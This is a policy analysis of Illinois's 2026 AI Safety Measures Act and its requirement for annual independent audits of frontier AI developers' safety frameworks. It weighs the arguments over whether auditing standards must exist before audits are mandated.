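# Auditing AI developers' safety frameworks before auditing standards exist

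## What an audit needs and what Illinois has required

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. It covers which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, what result would count as too dangerous, and what the developer will do if a model reaches that point. Several of the largest developers publish one. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the first law in the United States that requires such companies to have an outsider check every year whether they do what they have published. The law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the Illinois General Assembly as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). The audit requirement starts in 2028, and auditors must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

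Nobody has yet written auditing standards for AI safety. Trade associations opposed the Illinois audit clause largely for that reason, and supporters replied that requiring audits by law would get standards written. The two sides disagree about who should write the rules and whether the rules must exist before the first audit. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what an audit involves and what the Illinois text requires. Even specialist lawyers have described those requirements in conflicting ways.

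### The parts of an audit

The most familiar audit is of a company's annual accounts. The company's management prepares the accounts and answers for them, which makes it the responsible party. The accounts are the subject, and the auditor judges them against criteria, which here are accounting rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue. The auditor gathers evidence by asking the bank to confirm balances, reading contracts and counting stock in the warehouse. The auditor has to be independent of the company, since others can't put much trust in a check by someone who gains from a good result. At the end, the auditor signs a conclusion that lenders and shareholders can rely on without repeating the work.

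An auditor's conclusion can give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests extensively and states a positive opinion, such as that the accounts are sound. For limited assurance, the auditor tests less and states only that they noticed nothing wrong.

An audit of an AI developer under the Illinois Act has the same parts. The developer is the responsible party, and its conduct is the subject. The criteria are the duties in the Act and the promises in the developer's own framework. Evidence might include records of safety tests, minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and logs of who had access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An outside firm examines all this and signs a report. Most of the difficulty is in the criteria and in deciding how much evidence is enough.

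### Three meanings of "standards"

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress called the audit requirement premature. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights report *Show Your Work* (2026), they cited a lack of auditing methodologies, certified auditors and canonical safety standards. These are separate gaps that different bodies might fill, though people on both sides tend to describe them all as missing "standards".

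**Criteria** specify what the developer must have done. For AI safety, they exist only in part. The Illinois Act lists ten matters that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to incidents, and risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, but the developer decides what the framework says about each. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices, though the legislature did not specify any. How well an auditor can use the resulting criteria depends on how precisely the developer writes them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a commitment that a developer "may also solicit external expert input", which a company can keep without consulting anyone. The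 Center observes that nobody can meaningfully audit such a commitment.

**Auditing standards** set out how an auditor should plan the work, how much evidence to collect, what to document and what form the opinion should take. An auditor of a safety framework would need to know, for instance, whether to examine every release decision in the year or a sample, and whether a written record that a test took place is enough or someone must check the raw results. No recognised body has settled these questions for AI safety. In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers specifically to the profession's written standards for auditing financial statements. Accountants also have attestation standards for examining things other than financial statements, but whether those are sufficient for auditing safety frameworks is in dispute.

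**Auditor qualification rules** determine who may do the work, what ties to the client disqualify them, and who can discipline them. A certified public accountant holds a state licence and can lose it, but there is no equivalent licence for auditing AI safety. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", without comprehensive standards for audit procedures or robust frameworks for auditors' professional conduct. The groups were opposing an auditing bill and had reason to describe the gap as wide. The committee's staff had no such reason, but they similarly concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework setting out who may audit, by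 what standards, and with what safeguards for independence and competence.

Progress on one of these does little for the others. Even a licensed auditor with a rigorous method can say nothing useful about a vague promise. If the promises are precise but there is no agreed method, two honest auditors could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions because one read the policies and the other checked whether staff followed them.

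### Auditing a company, testing a model

Suppose a framework says that before releasing a model, the developer will test whether it gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. If the score exceeds a stated level, the developer will hold the release until it has added safeguards. An outsider could ask several quite different questions about this commitment.

If a developer's framework says it will hold back a model that reaches a stated level on a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, there are three things to check. The first is whether the developer ran the test, recorded the score honestly and held the release when required. This is an audit of conduct, and the evidence is mostly records and staff accounts. The second is whether the model does help with biological weapons, which requires testing the model itself. This is the work of evaluators, outside organisations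 such as METR or Apollo Research that test AI models or review safety claims. The third is whether the test and the stated level were adequate. If a developer follows a poor framework to the letter, an auditor who checks only conduct would have to report that it complied.

The Illinois Act covers outside evaluators and auditors in separate provisions. A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations, and a large developer's transparency report on a new model must state how far such evaluators were involved. California and New York have similar provisions. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), describe those provisions as a policy commitment that the developer describes for itself, rather than a requirement to undergo an audit. A developer could therefore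 satisfy the evaluator provision by describing a modest use of outside testing, but it must hire an auditor.

The Illinois audit is, by design, a weak test of whether a framework is adequate. The thresholds in a framework are those "used by the large frontier developer", and the Act sets no minimum for them. A framework must cover how the developer reviews the adequacy of its mitigations before deploying a model, so an auditor can check that this review took place, but the Act does not require the auditor to repeat it. A developer may also change its framework, and therefore the criteria it is audited against, during the year, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. By contrast, a federal discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have auditors assess whether the framework itself is adequate, according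 to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Who must undergo an audit, and from when

The audit requirement applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that meets two tests. First, it must have trained, or begun training, a frontier model, which the Act defines as a general-purpose model built with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Second, the company and its affiliates must together have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the Act can cover a small laboratory inside a large group even if the laboratory sells nothing itself.

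A framework must manage "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

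The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, so both duties start on the same day for a developer that already qualifies by then. The Act does not specify what period the first audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial would also be an early chance to decide what such an audit involves in practice.

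### What the auditor must check

The clause calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is Section 10 of the Act, headed "Frontier AI framework". The audit therefore covers more than the duty to have a framework, but not the whole Act.

| Duty | Place in the Act | Within the audit's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish, implement and comply with a framework | Section 10(a) | Yes |
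| Review the framework yearly; publish and justify material changes | Section 10(b) | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Section 10(c) | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | Section 10(e) | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | Section 10(f) | Yes |
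| Redact published documents only for permitted reasons, and explain the redactions | Section 10(g) | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Section 15 | No |
| File a disclosure statement with the state and pay fees | Section 18 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous reporting channel | Section 20 | No |

Commentators describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues, Latham & Watkins and another law firm, Cooley, read it as covering compliance with the whole Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads it more narrowly, as a check of the developer against its own published framework. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, write of audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds more like an evaluator's work. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises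 the Bar on Frontier AI*, and Wilson Sonsini, a further law firm, both refer to the Act's framework requirements, which is the closest reading to the text if that phrase means everything in Section 10.

The wording favours the reading in the table. Elsewhere in the same subsection, the drafters wrote "this Act" when they meant the whole statute, so "this Section" looks deliberate. But the Act lets a developer comply with a designated federal regime instead, if that regime requires independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and its "critical safety incident reporting" on terms at least equivalent to those in Illinois. That condition is the one piece of evidence against this reading, because it makes more sense if the drafters believed their own audit covered incident reporting. A cautious auditor could include incident reporting, though any auditor would have to look at how the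 developer identifies and responds to incidents, since the framework must address that.

The ban on misleading statements deserves more attention than the law firms have given it, because it makes auditing a developer's conduct harder to separate from testing its models. If a developer has announced that its model poses little risk of helping with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance with Section 10(f) has to consider whether the announcement was false or misleading. Comparing it with the developer's internal test results may be enough, but if those tests were poor, the auditor may need technical help to recognize that. The Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which limits how much the auditor has to investigate, though judging reasonableness also takes some expertise.

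### Who may audit, and what the auditor may see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore plausibly qualify by hiring AI safety specialists as contractors, as could a small technical organisation that can show it is able to conduct an audit. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, expected both types of candidate. CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that he mentioned a growing group of "small boutique firms" and the large international accounting firms. Latham & Watkins are less optimistic about the near term. They think traditional auditors may lack the safety expertise, and safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the institutional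 independence that the Act requires.

The Act bars a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules prohibit the more obvious conflicts of interest, such as an auditor owning shares in the developer. They do not expressly prevent an auditor from selling consulting services to the same developer, auditing it year after year, or hiring its former safety staff. It is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest" because the legislature did not define the term. The auditor must disclose its procedures for managing conflicts and any conflicts of interest held by people working on the audit, so some of these ties should at least become known.

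The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The clause does not mention staff interviews or access to the models, although one could argue that some model access is necessary to answer some questions. The federal discussion draft lists personnel as well as materials and records.

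To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer may impose security protocols on the auditor. It may require review on its own premises and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. But an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it hard to show later what evidence supported a conclusion, and anyone reviewing the quality of the audit would have little to examine. Auditing standards would normally specify how to document an audit under such restrictions.

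### The report, its readers and the penalties

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where applicable. It must also assess in detail the developer's internal controls, which are the procedures a company uses to make sure it meets its commitments and obligations, including whether named senior people have real authority over them. Finally, it must identify the personnel involved in the audit, describe how conflicts of interest were handled, set out the methodology and the kinds of information reviewed, and include the lead auditor's signature.

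Much depends on "substantially" and "material" here, and the legislature defined neither. If a developer ran nine of the ten tests in its framework before a release, whether it substantially complied presumably depends on which test it skipped, and there is no agreed way to rank the tests. The Act also does not specify whether the conclusion should give reasonable or limited assurance. An auditor who did far less work could therefore use much the same words as one who did far more, although an attentive reader could tell them apart by the account of methodology.

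The full report goes to the developer, which must keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the state's attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. Even on request, the agency and the attorney general get access to the report "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently thought the state might come to hold one, but the audit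 clause gives the state no direct way to obtain one.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, through civil actions. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company in scope, with revenue just above $500 million, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. A developer is liable if it fails to have the audit done, publish or transmit a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework, or if it makes a prohibited misleading statement. A poor audit result is not in itself a violation, but a report that describes departures from the framework gives the attorney general initial evidence for a case. Cooley warn clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". This risk gives a developer a reason to prefer an auditor who writes cautiously.

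### What the Act leaves unsaid

The Act names no body to write, interpret or revise auditing standards. It creates no licence or register for auditors, although the agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements. It provides for no inspection of auditors' work and no penalty for auditors who do it badly. The developer chooses the auditor without anyone's approval, and the clause does not stop it from switching auditors the following year.

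The legislature also gave no official express power to make rules about the audits, although a separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, combined third-party audits of large frontier developers with rulemaking by the attorney general. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency could still issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit looks like. The agency must also report to the legislature each year from January 2029 and may then recommend changes to the Act, but developers may already have commissioned their first audits by then. A federal regime could supply what is missing and stand in for the Illinois rules, but Congress had not enacted a comprehensive one when CBS News published *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, after the November 2026 elections.

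The attorney general may be able to challenge a poor audit indirectly. The office can penalise a developer that fails to have an audit performed "as required", and could argue that a careless audit, or one by an unqualified firm, does not count. A judge would then have to decide what "generally accepted auditing standards" means for AI safety. Until such a case arises, the meaning of the phrase depends on the auditors and their contracts with the developers who hire them.

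## The case for writing standards before requiring audits

Critics of the Illinois audit clause want the standards settled first because they say developers cannot comply with a duty to undergo audits that nobody knows how to perform. They also argue that a legislature that requires audits without standards leaves private firms to make up the standards themselves. A critic can hold both views by arguing that firms will sell something called an audit whether or not a sound method exists. Otherwise the two are in some tension, because the first assumes that no auditor is ready and the second assumes that some will start anyway.

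### A duty that nobody can meet

NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) gives the fullest statement of the first complaint. The trade association submitted it to the House Executive Committee on 26 May, the day before the House passed the bill. Amy Bos, its vice president of government affairs, wrote that AI safety auditing had no recognised certification standards, licensing, oversight or defined method. She argued that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. Bos said she was not simply asking for more time. She accepted that auditors might eventually emerge, but objected that the bill gave nobody the job of developing what they would need.

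Bos is right about the gap in standards, and the enacted law still doesn't assign anyone to write them. But "impossible" overstates the difficulty for developers. The Act requires a developer to retain a competent and independent third party, and that third party, rather than the developer, must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". If there are no such standards, the attorney general would struggle to prove that an audit departed from them. The $3 million maximum also applies only to repeat violations, and the amount of any penalty depends on the violation's severity. Developers therefore face uncertainty about whether a given audit will count, which is a real problem but a smaller one than Bos describes.

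Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that would have to comply with the bill, supported it, which suggests they expect to be able to comply. But they may expect an easy audit, since they write the frameworks the auditor will check.

Bos also warned that the audits would become "theater", creating an appearance of accountability without the ability to assess compliance. This argument is better than the one about impossibility, because it doesn't depend on harm to developers. Suppose an auditor reads a company's policies, interviews nobody and signs a favourable report. Readers who assume that the auditor tested the policies in practice would be worse informed than if they had no report. The Act requires the auditor to describe its methodology, which would help a careful reader, but most people will probably see only the developer's summary.

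Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of Chamber of Progress, another trade group, said the bill would make companies "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The Act addresses much of the security concern by letting developers keep the work on their own premises and restrict copying. Developers would still have to decide which auditors to trust without a licence or register to guide them.

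NetChoice's economic objections are weaker. Bos argued that startups would bear a disproportionate burden and that frontier development would move to friendlier states. The audit duty applies only to companies with group revenue above $500 million, so it will cover few startups. Moving offices would also achieve little, because the Act's audit clause sets no condition on where a developer is based, and its separate disclosure duty covers any large developer that deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois.

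Anthropic once took a more careful version of the standards-first position. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company expected in 2024 that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing. It thought that industry, government and academia should first try out a testing regime and learn from it, because "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and auditing. In the passages the committee quotes, he cites growing risks and does not claim that the standards have matured. The uncertainty Anthropic described in 2024 may therefore remain, even though the company no longer considers it reason enough to wait.

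### Which of the vague terms became law

NetChoice also complained that auditors could not measure compliance with undefined terms. Bos asked whether "unreasonable catastrophic risk" meant a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe or a 0.01 per cent chance, and whether "meaningful human oversight" meant that a person must review every decision or every tenth one. She also said that nobody could audit a rule about causing children "severe emotional distress", because children react differently.

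Only the phrase about human oversight is in the law. The law does not ban deploying a model that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk" or address children's emotional distress, and neither did the version the Senate passed on 21 May, five days before the testimony. Both terms appear in a separate Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That bill would have prohibited large developers from using or deploying a model that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk, and would have required plans for protecting minors who use chatbots. NetChoice seems to have carried its objections over from one bill to the other.

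The phrase about oversight matters less in the enacted law than Bos feared. It is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so it helps determine which dangers a framework must address. The Act does not specify how much oversight developers must provide, so no auditor has to certify that they provided enough. An auditor might have to decide whether a developer wrongly left out a case in which a person was loosely supervising the model, but that is a much narrower question than how often a human must check a model's decisions.

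Bos's question about probabilities partly remains. Under the Act, each developer chooses its own thresholds, so each has to answer the question itself and may answer it vaguely.

NetChoice, a trade association, could have made a stronger case against two undefined terms in the law, "substantially complied" and "material deviations", but it did not object to them. Both were added during the bill's passage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, would have had auditors list "any identified instances of noncompliance". That wording is clearer but harsher on developers, because auditors would have had to report minor lapses too.

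### How private firms could come to write the rules

The delegation argument starts from a remark by Ninia Linero, who represents TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. She told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would be "requiring private actors to make highly subjective determinations" without established national standards or certifications, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, had made a similar point a week earlier, saying he saw nothing in the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor.

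Neither of them named the accounting firms in those remarks, nor did NetChoice in its testimony. The people who named them were mostly supporters of the bill. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed it, told WIRED that people broadly expected AI laboratories to be able to use the Big Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The full argument therefore combines the critics' complaint with an expectation about the Big Four that came mostly from supporters.

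The argument for writing standards first begins with Illinois, which has required audits to follow standards that nobody has written for AI safety. A developer that faces penalties would want an auditor whose work it can defend. Developers would therefore hire the large accounting firms, which have the staff, are used to signing opinions, and know controls and assurance. With no AI safety standard to follow, each firm would adapt its own manuals. After a few years, those adapted methods would count as "generally accepted" because auditors of AI developers commonly used them. The attorney general and the courts would have nothing else to measure an audit against, so they would defer to the firms' methods. The firms would then in effect have made public rules about catastrophic risk, and neither the legislature nor safety researchers would have had any formal part in writing them.

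Critics have some reason to worry about who these firms answer to. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* describes a Senate investigation that accused KPMG of "willful blindness" over its audits of Silicon Valley Bank and two other lenders that later failed. The panel thought firms had an incentive to overlook their obligations in order to keep clients. Illinois developers will also choose and pay their auditors. The history of financial auditing is the best place to look for evidence of whether accountants write good rules when left to themselves.

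#### The wording of the Act

The bill's 11 May draft required auditors only to work in line with "best practices", which does not favour any profession. The drafters added the accountants' phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" before the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* lists four floor amendments before it passed. CNHI report that the amendments made that week clarified who could audit and what an audit should include. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency.

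The complaint about missing standards seems to have helped bring in the phrase that now gives accountants an advantage. The drafters needed to show that not just anyone could do the audit, and they could use a familiar term from accounting. Curran was evidently satisfied, since he became a co-sponsor and called the bill "a bold first step", as Governing reported.

#### The search for a defensible auditor

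Fines alone are unlikely to drive developers to the Big Four. A company with billions in revenue can afford $1 million, or even $3 million. It has more to lose from a report that investors and customers don't believe, especially since several AI companies are, according to WIRED, heading for very large stock market listings. Investors already know the Big Four from financial accounts. A developer that mainly wanted to persuade AI researchers might prefer METR or another specialist, whose name would mean more to them. Both motives are plausible, and the law favours neither.

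#### Whether accounting firms will get the work

The Big Four accounting firms have been preparing for AI audits. In July 2025, MY-CPE, a training site for accountants, described them as "hustling to become the gatekeepers of AI accountability". *Building the architecture before the crash*, a contributed article in Accounting Today, argues that the profession can begin without a legislative mandate because auditing an AI system would be "internal control auditing applied to a new subject". The Illinois report format also suits the firms because it calls for an assessment of internal controls and a lead auditor's signature, both routine in accounting.

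Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reach a similar view. They say that checking an organisation against a stated set of controls is "precisely the form the law demands", and that the accounting firms know how to do it. They expect the firms to hire technical staff easily but to have trouble fitting that expertise into an audit method. They are less optimistic about the evaluators, who test models and often have research relationships with the developers. They call such relationships "the one arrangement the statute forbids", but that overstates the law, since the Act bars a financial interest and does not mention research ties. Both men also run an AI assurance company, AIQA Global, so they would benefit if neither accounting firms nor evaluators seemed fully suited to the work.

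Accounting firms also have business ties to AI developers. The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* lists deals between Anthropic and KPMG, Deloitte and PwC, and raises the question of which large firm could still sign Anthropic's audits without a conflict. EY audits the accounts of Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg Government. As with consulting contracts, it is uncertain whether these ties count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois Act. Ordinary fees probably do not, but a revenue-sharing alliance might. A strict reading could leave a developer with only one or two eligible firms among the Big Four, which might push it towards a specialist or give the remaining firms even more influence over audit methods.

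The specialists also have existing work to build on. Wisor thought that developers might turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and Averi. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out how outsiders might rigorously assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. The paper has more than 40 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and came out in January, some months before the Illinois Senate took up the audit clause. An accounting firm that ignored such work would find it hard to claim that its own method was the only accepted one. Accounting firms will therefore probably do some of the first audits, but it is far from certain that they will do all of them.

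#### From working method to accepted standard

Auditing practices could settle quickly, because only a handful of companies are likely to qualify as large frontier developers. Two or three auditing firms could cover all of them in the first year, and each firm would have reason to copy methods that had not led to lawsuits against the others.

The Act makes this copying easier, because the developer's published report must describe the auditor's methodology. Protecting an auditor's proprietary method is not a permitted ground for redaction. Rival firms will therefore see roughly how an audit was done, but so will researchers and journalists, who can criticise the method before it becomes established. They will see much less of the evidence behind the audit. The Act exempts the auditor's working papers from public records requests, even if the state obtains them.

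If accounting firms and evaluators both take on clients in 2028, they may well use different methods for years, and then neither method would be generally accepted. The critics' forecast is most plausible if one type of auditor dominates from the start.

#### Whether the state would defer

This is the most speculative part of the argument, because no case has tested the clause. In the critics' favor, a judge deciding what "generally accepted" means would naturally ask what auditors in the field accept, and an accounting firm that had completed several audits would be a persuasive witness.

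But the Act requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards "and best practices". The attorney general could therefore argue that an audit fell short of best practices even though it followed the common method. Evaluators' published work would then be useful evidence against an accounting firm. It is unclear whether the attorney general's office would have the expertise or willingness to bring such a case over a penalty of $1 million. If it never does, the firms' methods will be accepted by default.

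### The developers as rule-writers

Another objection to the delegation argument is that the most important rules are the developers' own frameworks rather than auditing methods. Each developer writes the framework its auditor checks it against, so even an excellent audit may only confirm that the developer ran a weak test. On this view, critics should focus on the developers rather than the accountants.

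Developers influence more than their own frameworks. Concerns from Anthropic and others shaped the amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit. Each developer will also choose its auditor and negotiate the contract, including how long the work takes and whom the auditor may interview, as far as the Act leaves those matters open.

This reply is largely right about the Act as it stands, but it doesn't resolve the concern about auditors. Promises in a framework are often vague, so somebody has to decide what counts as keeping them. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing and its auditor accepts a one-page memo as proof, the auditor has in practice set the standard for appropriate testing. Developers who know which documents an auditor asks for could also write commitments that produce those documents and avoid commitments that are harder to prove. Developers and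 auditors would then likely work out the rules between them, which is arguably worse than either side writing them alone, since both would gain from audits that are predictable and easy to pass.

Writing auditing standards first would not stop a developer from promising very little in its safety framework, however good the rules on evidence and sampling were. To prevent that, a legislature or regulator would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks themselves, and NetChoice did not ask for any.

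### What the critics asked for

NetChoice asked the committee to reject the bill or at least delete the audit clause. As an alternative, Bos suggested an independent study of whether the necessary standards and qualified evaluators exist or could realistically be established. Any audit duty would begin only after the study was complete and any missing standards and evaluators were in place.

The request for a study was reasonable. Illinois legislators had done something like it informally. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said that he had consulted legal staff and that a working group of lawmakers had researched whether any companies could perform the audits, according to Rewind 93.5. He concluded that specialist firms and large accounting firms could, but this left open what method they would use. A proper study could have addressed both who could do the audits and how in the 19 months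 between the bill's passage and the start of the audit duty.

Starting audits only once standards exist is riskier. NetChoice proposed no body to write the standards and no deadline for finishing them, so the audits might never begin. A legislature could fix this by appointing a standard-setter and giving it a deadline. California's SB 813 would create a public commission to set standards, though technology trade associations oppose that bill too.

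Waiting for standards before requiring audits also carries risks. In its analysis of an earlier bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio. The International AI Safety Report says that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advance suddenly. This warning is about evidence of risk, but the same difficulty applies to auditing methods.

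### Where legislators gave way

California has come close to requiring audits twice. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards before a model's release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state should not settle for a solution uninformed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a working group on frontier models, and SB 53, a lighter successor bill focused on transparency, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. In July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee amended SB 53 to require annual audits of whether developers comply with their own safety protocols. The committee set the start at 2030, explicitly to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

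This largely addressed the critics' concern, but SB 53 still became law without the audit clause, and by July 2026 California had enacted no independent audit requirement. Legislators narrowed the bill in other ways too, such as by removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers it covered. They may therefore have dropped the audit clause more as part of general bargaining over the bill than because of any judgement about standards.

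New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which favours audits, says the provision was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

These deletions are a small test of whether standards develop once there is no deadline. A year after the Assembly committee proposed its 2030 clause, it was still considering a bill to create a body that would write the standards. One year is too short to prove much, but California's experience doesn't support the idea that dropping an audit requirement helps standards develop.

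Illinois legislators kept the clause but made concessions. The 11 May draft would have started the audits in January 2027, a year earlier than the enacted law does. It would also have let state officials see, on request, audit reports redacted only as far as federal law required. The final text lets developers remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the state's copy as well.

### What the objectors stand to gain

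Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple, Amazon and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as partners, and Google is among the companies that WIRED expects the law to cover. Each year of delay spares such companies the cost of an audit and the risk of a public report that they broke their own promises. Chamber of Progress also opposed SB 53 before the committee added the bill's audit clause, so the lack of audit standards cannot be its only reason for opposing such laws. NetChoice says its testimony does not necessarily represent its members' views.

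Supporters have interests too. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told WIRED that the Illinois law would set "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". A company that already spends heavily on safety procedures gains if its rivals have to do the same.

The objectors' interests matter most for the proposal to delay audits until standards exist. Bos wrote that standards-setting organisations, regulators and "the industry itself" had all failed to develop any. AI companies have the technical staff and internal records needed to write useful standards. If audits had to wait for standards, those companies could postpone their own audits by being slow to help.

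## The case for requiring audits first

Supporters of the Illinois clause think audits should be required before standards exist. They argue that nobody will pay to develop an audit method, or to train people in it, until some company has to buy an audit. They also argue that if the requirement waits for standards, a developer that doesn't want an audit could delay it by helping to keep the standards unfinished. The argument about money is better supported, but it shows only that a mandate would produce audits and methods, not that auditors would come to share one set of standards.

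### How demand could produce standards

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the financial case most directly in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation that sponsors California's SB 813, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. They argue that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation". In their view, a legal requirement would create a market, which would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

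A firm has to pay to develop a method before it can audit a safety framework. It can recover that cost only if it finds clients, and developers have little reason to volunteer for a report that might show they broke their promises. If the law requires an audit every year, the firm can count on some clients and hire staff to serve them.

This argument explains where audit methods would come from better than where standards would. Firms earn fees by completing audits, and they gain little from agreeing with a rival about how much evidence is enough. Someone has to compare their methods and settle the differences. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that Freedman and Hadfield support, would license the verifiers, giving the licensing body a chance to do that. Illinois has no such body, so their argument supports the Illinois clause less than it does the federal bill.

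The market may also be very small. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Five audits a year might keep two or three firms busy. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks assessment capacity "will not materialize on its own" and will take years to build, so she would schedule public grants for new assessors early. If she is right, waiting without funding new assessors achieves little, but a mandate without that funding could also take effect before enough good auditors exist.

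### Whether developers could keep standards unfinished

The evidence that developers would stall is indirect, and most of it comes from California. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained about the lack of audit standards when they opposed AB 1405, a bill that its author now plans to use to set up a register of AI auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Chamber also opposes SB 813 unless legislators amend it, even though that bill would create a commission to write standards. The Chamber argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise, and contrasted them with established standards organisations, which convene thousands of experts "over many years". If the law required audits only after such a process finished, developers could go a long time without having to undergo one.

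The Chamber also raised fair questions, such as whether the commission's standards would be binding and whether the public could comment on them. Its opposition could be deliberate stalling, but it could also be ordinary business opposition to regulation, since many of its members will never build a frontier model. Either way, a group that asks for standards first may still oppose the body that would write them.

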